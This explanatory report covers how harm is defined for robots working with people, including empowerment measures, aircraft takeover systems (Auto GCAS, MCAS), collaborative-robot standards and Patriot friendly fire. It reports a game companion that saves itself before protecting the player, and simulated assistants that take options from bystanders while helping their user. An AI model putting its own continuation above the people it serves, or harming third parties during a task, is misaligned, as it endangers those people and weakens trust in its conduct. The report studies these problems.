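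A default level has its own weakness, because it misses harm that a third party makes up for. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob and that Eve, feeling sorry for him, gives him the same amount. Bob's utility isn't below the default, so the theft counts as harmless. This would happen often in teams whose members cover for one another. If the robot crushes the medic's radio and the drone soon brings her another, a record of harm based on how she ended up would omit the robot's mistake.

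### Keeping a partner's options open

Both definitions require some idea of what is good for the person. Salge and Polani's proposal avoids this by protecting what she is able to do. It uses empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states. For a single step, their formula is:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(S_{t+1}; A_t | r)

- **r** is the current state of the world.
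- **A_t** is the agent's action now, and **S_{t+1}** is what its sensors register afterward.
- **I** is mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the later reading disappear once one knows the action.
- **p(a)** is a way of choosing among the actions, with a probability for each. The formula uses whichever way gives the most information.

For longer periods, a sequence of actions replaces the single action. Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

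Suppose the medic can reach any of eight floor cells within a few moves, some of them in the corridor outside, and every move works as she intends. If she chooses among the eight with equal probability, learning her choice removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about where she will be. No other way of choosing gives more, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If a robot then parks in the doorway and leaves her only two cells, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though the robot hasn't touched her or her equipment.

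Empowerment also requires that her choices affect where she ends up. If the floor were so unstable that every move took her to a random cell, her empowerment would be 0, even though she could still end up in any of the eight.

The measure also doesn't account for what the cells are for. If the robot blocks the two that hold her medical supplies, six remain and she loses only about 0.4 bits. If it blocks four empty cells instead, she loses a full bit. Given that choice, a robot guided by empowerment alone would block the supplies, even though that stops her from treating patients. It would also give no weight to a very painful injury that didn't limit what she could do.

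Salge and Polani want a robot to protect three quantities:

- **The human's empowerment.** In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person has the most options when the robot's body blocks the laser, and fewer when the robot stands right beside her and gets in her way.
- **The robot's own empowerment.** It falls to zero if something destroys the robot or makes it stop working, so the robot has a reason to avoid damage. (Rules for robot self-protection raise problems of their own.)
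- **The human's influence over the robot.** Salge and Polani call this human-to-robot transfer empowerment, and measure how much information her actions can carry about the robot's later sensor readings. It is high if the robot responds to her reliably and zero if it has wandered off.

They offer these as rough counterparts to Asimov's laws, not as a complete ethics for robots. One advantage for teams is that the robot's own empowerment gives "harming the machine" a definite meaning. A medic who bends the drone's propellers reduces what it can do, whether or not a drone has interests.

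The three quantities can conflict. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Near the edge of that zone, her ability to stop the robot gives her influence over its position and reduces the robot's own control of it. Strictly ranking the human's empowerment first doesn't resolve the conflict. Salge and Polani expect that some tiny gain in it will nearly always be available, so the robot would almost never attend to anything else.

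In a computer game, a software companion chose its actions using a weighted sum of the quantities. When enemies threatened it and the player at the same time, it saved itself, let the player take minor damage, and only then protected her. This can look wrong at first, but Salge and Polani think it might be in the player's interest, since a small injury may be worth accepting to keep a companion. That depends on the companion having correctly predicted that the injury would be small.

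They suspect that a robot looking far enough ahead would need to consider only the human's empowerment, because a broken or unresponsive robot would leave her with fewer options later. They haven't tested this. Their evidence comes mostly from simple simulations, and the calculation quickly gets harder with more possible actions and longer periods. The robot would also need a good model of what the human can perceive and do, which is hard to get for a medic under a beam.

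### Rescue by restraint

Suppose the robot has freed the medic, and she may have a spinal injury. Strapping her to a stretcher takes away nearly all her empowerment for the next half hour. Letting her walk preserves it for now but might leave her paralyzed. A robot that looks ten minutes ahead would not strap her in, but one that looks a year ahead would. Salge and Polani consider the time horizon a critical limitation and think their method suits short-term interference best. They compare the problem to laws that restrict people now to prevent damage later.

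Some rescues directly injure the person being rescued. In an example by Beckers and colleagues, an automated car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence. This injures Bob, but less badly than the collision would have. We can value the outcomes for Bob at 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the collision.

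If doing nothing is the default action, the counterfactual formula implies that the car did not harm Bob, because hitting the fence was better for him than the collision would have been. Beckers and colleagues find that the car did harm him, but not "strictly", a term they don't use when the alternative would have turned out worse. This lets the manufacturer admit the injury and still defend the decision.

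Bob complains that the car never alerted him. He believes he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt. If he's right, alerting him was a better alternative and the car strictly harmed him. The counterfactual formula gives a harm of 0.5 when alerting him is the default. The manufacturer had limited the car to doing nothing or hitting the fence. Leaving an option out of the software can make a machine's decision look like the best available, so an investigator should also ask what the machine could have done with different software. Whether asking Bob first would have been worth the time is a separate calculation.

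### Risks a partner has accepted

Suppose the medic knows that a damaged wall may fall but decides to stay beside a patient who can't be moved. The robot can drag the medic to safety. That would improve her chance of surviving but defeat the purpose for which she accepted the risk.

Under Richens and colleagues' formula, whether dragging the medic away harms her depends on her own preferences. If she values staying with the patient more than the extra safety, dragging her away does expected harm compared with leaving her alone. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's utility too, but they also allow someone else's, such as a parent's view of whether a child should have ice cream. If a designer gave the robot a utility function that counted only survival, the answer for the medic would be the opposite. The robot would then judge harm to her by someone else's values, as the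 parent does for the child.

Neither definition has a separate term for consent. Consent can still affect what counts as harm through the utility function, if the partner cares about making her own decisions, or through the default, if the team agrees that members leave one another's informed choices alone. Richens and colleagues come close to addressing consent when they suggest that Alice may mind a loss more if her assistant caused it by overriding her bet than if the market caused it.

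Empowerment handles part of this well, because an option adds to a person's empowerment even if she never uses it. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent might like being able to jump off a cliff but wouldn't jump. A robot could likewise keep the medic's escape route clear while she works. But her death would reduce her empowerment to zero, and the measure doesn't account for her having agreed to the risk, so the robot would also have a reason to drag her out if the wall looked likely to fall.

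### Helping one person at another's expense

A robot can also protect one partner by taking options away from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. Some assistants could push or pull boxes that blocked people's paths, and others could move any box. The assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment without knowing what either person wanted. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

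They measure the loss by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

bystander's loss = bystander's empowerment with the reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms add up empowerment over a whole run, giving less weight to later steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss is positive whenever ηδ > ε, even if the assistant doesn't know that the bystander exists. η measures how much more often the trained assistant picks actions that help the user but leave the bystander worse off, δ is the least the bystander loses from each such action, and ε is the most the bystander can gain from everything else.

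More capable assistants didn't always take more from the bystander, and the results varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. This suggests that designers can reduce the damage without making the assistant less capable.

However, this measure can miss a loss of options. Yang and colleagues use "effective" empowerment, which is the mutual information for the actions people actually take, rather than the maximum over all the ways they could act. Someone who always walks to the same cell has an effective empowerment of 0, and it would still be 0 if a robot blocked the other seven cells. The simulated people also followed fixed policies, so they couldn't learn to work around the assistant as a real teammate might.

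Yang and colleagues mention an obvious fix, adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal, but don't study it. Someone would then have to choose how much weight to give each person's empowerment. Suppose the robot shifts rubble so that the medic can reach eight cells instead of two, while a second rescuer can reach two instead of eight. With equal weights, total empowerment is 4 bits before and after, so the robot has no reason to avoid restricting the second rescuer.

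## Automatic takeovers in aircraft

Engineers who let software take the controls from a pilot must decide whether an unnecessary takeover is worse than a missed rescue. The US Air Force ranked rescue last for its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), below avoiding unnecessary takeovers. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a function called MCAS that could also move the controls without a pilot's command, and two aircraft crashed after it acted on false readings.

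*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls Auto GCAS arguably a successful case of human-autonomy teaming, although it contains no machine learning. It performs a preset maneuver under preset conditions, so it is automation as this report has used the term. But it takes full control of a fighter jet for a few seconds, which is more authority than most machines with greater autonomy have.

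### When the pilot can't answer

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the turn became a dive that took the jet from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. Around the time of the instructor's third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

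Controlled flight into terrain is the Air Force's term for an accident in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the fighters the Air Force lost over forty years to these accidents. More training did not prevent them, and neither a pilot's total experience nor recent flying predicted them.

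Warnings didn't solve the problem either. They had to leave the pilot time to react, so they often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots also missed warnings when overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. An automatic recovery doesn't have to wait for the pilot to react, so it can start when it's already too late for a warning to help, and starting later means it interrupts fewer flights.

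### From terrain map to recovery

Griffin and colleagues describe a process that runs continuously during flight:

1. **Terrain data:** the software uses satellite navigation to place the aircraft on a stored digital map of ground elevation. It scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into any turn, and divides it into strips across the flight path. It keeps the highest point in each strip, which gives a simple side view of the terrain.
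2. **Trajectory prediction:** it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. **Trigger:** it lays that path over the terrain profile. If any part of the path touches the profile, it requests a recovery.
4. **Recovery maneuver:** the flight controls roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. They can cancel the pilot's stick inputs if necessary.
5. **Return of control:** the maneuver stops once the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot flies on.

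A prototype from the 1980s used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below but couldn't detect a mountain ahead. The stored map fixed this in 1992, but the system then depended on the map and on an accurate position for the aircraft.

The second step predicts the path of the recovery, not the path the aircraft is already on. A jet diving steeply at the ground may still have plenty of room to pull out, and the software leaves it alone. Hobbs and colleagues explain the principle with a car driving toward a wall. If the car can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, its highest safe speed is:

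v = √(2ad)

A car 36 meters from a wall, with brakes that slow it by 8 meters per second every second, can stop in time only if it is going 24 meters per second or slower. At 25, it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. A safety system must therefore act while recovery is still possible, rather than wait until a collision has begun.

The software does not need to detect whether the pilot is conscious to make this calculation, because a pilot who was paying attention would already have pulled up. The F-35A version adds a prompt. It first urges the pilot to act and takes temporary control if there is no response, according to a company statement reported in Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

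### Why avoiding collisions comes last

The designers derived every detailed requirement from three general ones, in this order:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere (or "do not impede"): it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the system follows the higher-ranked one. If an attempt to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or disrupt the mission, the system becomes inactive. Hobbs and colleagues list cases in which it must not start a recovery, including during aerial refueling, during landing, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or the angle between its wings and the oncoming air is too large. A sudden climb behind a tanker, for example, could cause a collision.

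Auto GCAS must also stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make the jet roll upside down and pull into the ground. Software monitors check for missing signals and implausible values before they allow a takeover. These monitors were important because some of the equipment that supplies Auto GCAS has no backup, although the part that commands the maneuver runs on redundant flight computers.

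The second requirement takes priority over the third because pilots can switch the system off. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that operators will turn off automation that constantly interferes, and that it then can't protect anyone. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot, which creates another danger.

A less protective system could be safer overall if pilots switch it off less often. Suppose one system prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on a tenth of the flights that would otherwise end in a collision. It then prevents 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%, of collisions. A second system that prevents only 90%, but that pilots always leave on, would save more people.

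The order also implies a baseline for measuring harm. A pilot whose Auto GCAS shuts down because of a fault is no worse off than if his F-16 had never had the system, though he loses the rescue a working system would have provided. The designers measured harm against an F-16 without Auto GCAS, so they accepted some failures to help in exchange for fewer injuries caused by the system itself. That seems right for equipment added to an aircraft that pilots already knew how to fly, but it would be harder to justify if pilots had begun to rely on being rescued.

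### Acting at the last moment

In 1995, researchers ran a flight study to find out what pilots would count as interference. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Afterward they rated the timing of the recovery and their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify recoveries that pilots had started sooner or later than they meant to.

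The researchers measured the results as "time available", meaning the time left before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that pilots would not regard a takeover as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. The system therefore has about a second and a half in which it can take over without annoying an alert pilot and still save an unconscious one.

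Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which works badly because aircraft descend at different rates. The student's F-16 fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second. At 900 feet per second, an aircraft falls 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. At 200 feet per second, it falls only 300 feet in that time, so a system that always acted at 1,350 feet above the lowest point of recovery would start more than five seconds too early.

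Waiting also gives the software better information. Five seconds before the limit, a diving pilot may be unconscious or about to pull up, and the software can't distinguish the two. If he still hasn't acted with one second left, the second explanation is much less likely, and the software has gained this evidence without requiring a response from him.

This leaves little room for error in the map, the position or the predicted path. Engineers can add a safety buffer above the terrain, but a larger buffer makes the system act earlier and uses up part of the 1.5 seconds. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the buffers for low-level flying and gives less protection. They can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off.

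### The record and its limits

The system was in service on F-16s by the fall of 2014. In the most recent official count, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September of that year. An executive at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has said it saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

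The counts don't all agree. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also reports 11 aircraft saved, but quotes an official who said 15 people were alive because of the system. The larger number might include other incidents or passengers in two-seat jets.

Every count of saves depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the system. Some pilots who lose consciousness wake up in time to recover. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. He fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before radio calls from another pilot roused him, and he landed safely. If a system intervened early, its count would probably include some pilots like him who would have recovered without it. Auto GCAS intervenes only when a pilot has almost no time left, so its saves are more convincing, although a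 few of the pilots might still have pulled up.

Air Combat Command reports that tests before Auto GCAS entered service included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, with no failures. The laboratory says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain. That figure is the share of past accidents that the design would have prevented, not a success rate measured in service. It also leaves out crashes that happen because a pilot has turned the system off or begun to fly differently.

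Auto GCAS can't yet protect some aircraft. Early F-16s have analog flight computers, so engineers had to design a digital add-on before the software could command them. Taiwan was still waiting for its version of the system when one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor pilot warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails.

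Other fleets have adopted Auto GCAS regardless. The F-35 began receiving it in 2019, and the program office expected it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the fleet's life, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### What made pilots trust it

Pilots initially disliked the idea of a system that takes full control of their aircraft, a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory recalls in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*. The laboratory studied what changed their minds. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and looked for common themes in their answers.

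The lack of false alarms was the most important reason the test pilots trusted the system. One pilot in earlier research thought that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work repeatedly, and because the roll and pull-up resembled what they would have done themselves. A more elaborate escape path might sometimes save more height, but pilots would find it harder to predict.

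They also valued a cue on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. Two arrowheads move toward each other as a takeover approaches, showing the pilot how close the aircraft is to the limit. Lyons and colleagues worry that this cue could also encourage risk. A pilot in mock combat might use the arrowheads to dive lower than he would otherwise dare, or might assume that Auto GCAS will always save him. The designers had assumed that pilots would keep flying as they had before.

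Fifteen test pilots are a small and unusual group, because they know far more than most pilots about how the system works and some level of trust may have been a condition of doing the job. The laboratory therefore extended the research to operational F-16 pilots. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed these pilots about how their opinions developed, including how stories they had heard affected them and how the system affected their own behavior. According to slides presented to the National Academies, the laboratory's whole 2015–2018 study sampled about 500 F-16 pilots.

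Pilots' trust matters because they can switch the system off, and it can only help those who leave it on. High trust alone isn't evidence that the system is safe.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some rare conditions. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the plane feel and fly like other 737s. A sensor measured the angle of attack, which is how high the nose points relative to the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings lose lift. When the sensor showed that the angle was too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

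Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed maneuvers, then extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on each activation from about 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement to about 2.5, which gave MCAS about four times the authority. It also removed an independent check, the requirement for a high g-force before MCAS could act.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. To see why this was dangerous, suppose that one flight in 100,000 really calls for MCAS and that a sensor gives a false high reading on another one in 100,000. When a high reading comes in, it is then equally likely to be true or false. If both sensors had to agree, and their failures were independent, a false activation would happen on only one flight in 10 billion. (Real failures aren't always independent, and the rates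 here are invented.)

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, traced the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that was the only source of data for MCAS (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, but the crew's defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem.

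MCAS kept activating because the faulty sensor continued to show a high angle of attack even when the nose went down. With a working sensor, the reading would have fallen and MCAS would have stopped. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches on the control column, but this only paused MCAS, which could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, so it didn't limit the total. If a pilot reverses 2 degrees each time, then after five activations the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees further toward nose-down than at the start, the same as after one full activation that the pilot didn't reverse.

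AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. Boeing had followed US guidance, which assumed pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators concluded that these assumptions about the crew were wrong and didn't fit the hazard rating of "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

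Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed. In *Case Study Lion Air 610*, Albright (2019) explains that the company wanted to avoid extra training and assumed that pilots would handle a malfunction like a fault they already knew. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electric power to the stabilizer. But the Lion Air pilots first had to work out what was happening while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, so they were responsible for the outcome without knowing what they had to overrule.

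The second crash shows that telling pilots how to respond was not enough. After Lion Air 610, Boeing and US regulators sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor as instructed. They couldn't turn the stabilizer by hand at that speed, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

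### Comparing the two designs

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Position, flight data and a terrain map, with monitors that block a takeover after a fault | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Limits of authority | A roll and pull-up that end when the terrain is clear | About 2.5 degrees per activation, but no separate limit on the total |
| Repetition | Needs another predicted collision | The same false reading could trigger it repeatedly |
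| Pilot override | Interrupt the maneuver or turn the system off | Pause it with the column switches or cut power to the stabilizer |
| Disclosure | Training, a display cue, and notice when a recovery starts and ends | Nothing to pilots before the first crash |
| Testing | 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight | No examination of repeated false activations |

Redundant sensors explain only part of the difference between Auto GCAS and MCAS, because Auto GCAS also depends on some equipment without a backup. Its designers assumed that this equipment would sometimes fail and made the system inactive when it did. MCAS had no equivalent rule and acted on one sensor's reading, even while the pilot was repeatedly moving the stabilizer the other way.

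A pilot who resists an automatic takeover may be incapacitated or may disagree with it. The unconscious student in the F-16 might have been slumped against the stick, so Auto GCAS must be able to cancel his inputs for a moment. A crew that reverses the same automatic movement several times is evidently awake and disagrees. A machine could override inputs that may come from an unconscious pilot, but stop when a crew repeatedly reverses its action.

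Boeing later limited what MCAS can do. The revised software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, activates only once for each high reading, and can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to counter it with the control column. These limits keep the effects of an MCAS error small enough for the pilots to correct, even if the software doesn't detect the error. The Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

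Limiting authority in this way wouldn't suit every machine. A ground-avoidance system that could use only a gentle pull-up would have to start much earlier, when the pilot might still be in control, or it would fail to clear the terrain. Auto GCAS instead has a great deal of authority, but only very briefly and for one purpose.

Comparing lives saved with lives lost would be misleading, because the two systems had different tasks. Without Auto GCAS, a pilot who has reached the trigger point will probably hit the ground within seconds. The two airliners had no high angle of attack for MCAS to correct, so leaving the stabilizer alone would have been safer. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS also normally takes an aircraft away from the ground, while a needless nose-down push by MCAS takes it closer. Finally, there is no count of the flights on which MCAS worked as intended.

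The comparison also can't show which of the six differences mattered most, because MCAS was worse on all of them. The Lion Air crash involved poor maintenance records as well, and two accidents are too few to separate these causes. The Ethiopian crash does suggest that disclosure, at least in the form pilots received it, could not make up for the faults in the design.

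## Collisions with robots and friendly fire

Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, which is mapped and doesn't move, while a factory robot has to avoid people who walk around and reach for things. Engineers protect those people in a similar way, by calculating how much distance a stop requires and making the robot brake before the gap becomes smaller than that.

Factories traditionally used fences to keep people away from robots. Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, so they need other safeguards. The main international standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the applications and work cells built around it. In 2016, ISO/TS 15066 added detailed guidance on collaborative robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates that guidance, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, although ISO/TS 15066 should eventually become a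 standard of its own. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists other changes, including a way to test the maximum force of robots in one of two safety classes. It also lists new cybersecurity requirements, which matter because a speed limit gives little protection if an intruder can change it remotely.

Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four techniques for working with such robots:

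1. Safety-rated monitored stop: the robot holds still while a person is in its space.
2. Hand guiding: a person moves the robot directly.
3. Speed and separation monitoring: the robot keeps a minimum distance from people.
4. Power and force limiting: the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them.

### Keeping a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops if anyone gets too close. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe this as the job of external observer systems built into the work cell. The robot's safety therefore depends on equipment outside the robot. In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

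S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 meters per second while the robot moves toward her at 1 meter per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes uniformly for 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r·T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
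| B | How far the robot moves while braking, at half its original speed on average | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z | How far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensors detect it, plus errors in measuring positions | 0.20 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time would add 0.26 meters, because the person and the robot are both moving. If the robot slows to 0.25 meters per second, the same brakes stop it in 0.075 seconds and it needs only about 0.51 meters of separation. Slowing down can therefore let the robot keep working near someone.

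COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes how to check the result by measuring the space left once the robot has stopped. If testers use a stationary object in place of the person, this robot should stop at least 0.84 m from it. A real person would have walked 0.64 m of that distance before the robot stopped, and the other 0.20 m is the allowance for intrusion and error.

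The calculation assumes that the person walks straight toward the robot at a steady 1.6 meters per second. The assumed direction is cautious, since most people in a workshop are heading elsewhere, but the assumed speed is less so. Someone running at 3 meters per second would cover 1.2 meters while the robot was stopping, and the robot would cover another 0.25 meters. They would collide before it stopped, even if the sensors made no errors. A person who stumbles or lunges could also move faster than the formula allows.

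The method wouldn't work for the robot lifting a beam off the medic. The beam is already touching her, so requiring any minimum safe distance would rule out the lift.

### Limiting the force

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. According to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*, the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to prevent pain or discomfort, a stricter aim than preventing injury. They distinguish a brief bump, after which the person can recoil, from contact that clamps part of the body against something.

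For a brief bump, engineers can treat the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. The highest safe speed is then:

v = F / √(μk)

- **F** is the largest permitted force.
- **k** is the stiffness of the body part.
- **μ** combines the moving masses of the person and the robot: μ = m_h·m_r / (m_h + m_r).

Suppose the permitted force is 280 newtons and the robot's moving mass is 10 kg. If a hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter, the robot can safely hit it at up to about 1.36 meters per second. A chest is softer, at perhaps 25,000 newtons per meter, but it has about 40 kg of body behind it, so its safe speed is only 0.63 meters per second. The hand can be hit at a higher speed because it is light enough to be pushed aside. If it is resting against a table, it can't move, so the robot's entire 10 kg counts and the safe speed falls to about 0.32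 meters per second. The lower force limits for clamping would reduce that speed further.

A force that is harmless from a padded arm can cut someone if the robot is holding a blade, so designers have to consider the tool and the workpiece as well as the arm. Machine Design reports that the 2025 revision explicitly covers these parts of the application, which the 2011 version only implied.

These methods protect anyone who comes near the robot, so the robot doesn't need to identify them. A weapon can't protect allies this way, because it is meant to hit some people and objects and spare others. It needs reliable identification and limits on when it may fire.

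### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and shoots them down with missiles of its own. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed its performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its assigned job there was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But Patriot was also involved in three friendly-fire incidents:

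- **March 23:** a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator.
- **March 24:** a US F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.
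- **April 2:** Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In the F-16 case, a human damaged the machine because the Americans in the air believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The jet fired the same type of weapon that the crew in Kuwait had thought they were facing the day before.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, so there was about one such shootdown for every 20,000 flights. If enemy targets are rare enough, a system can classify nearly every friendly aircraft correctly and still make many of its launches at friendly aircraft. The error rate per observation was lower still, because a single flight might pass several batteries.

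### How Patriot mistook jets for missiles

The Tornado was descending toward its base when a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software classified missiles partly by their flight path. The Tornado's descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered many such missiles from around the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

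The software also considered whether the object answered an electronic challenge called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The battery sent a challenge in an encrypted mode and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have shown such a failure. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted mode as well, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into this battery. (It's unclear whether the Tornado could have answered in that mode either.)

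Failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is weak evidence that an aircraft is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't answer either. The Defense Science Board found that IFF's encrypted mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

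The battery also had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The UK inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, not that its software chose its own actions.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder. The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. That seems too strong, since the British inquiry concluded that a reply in the encrypted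 mode would have prevented the shootdown.

Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown disagree about what the radar was tracking. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others seem more credible. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) instead describes a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. An interceptor used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile and detected the jet instead.

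Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns and knew the cases well. But his 2017 account is largely personal recollection, and in 2007 he had described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. Central Command didn't explain why the operators were fooled. Either way, agreement between two batteries was weaker evidence than it looked, because similar equipment can produce the same error in both.

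### Who had authority to fire

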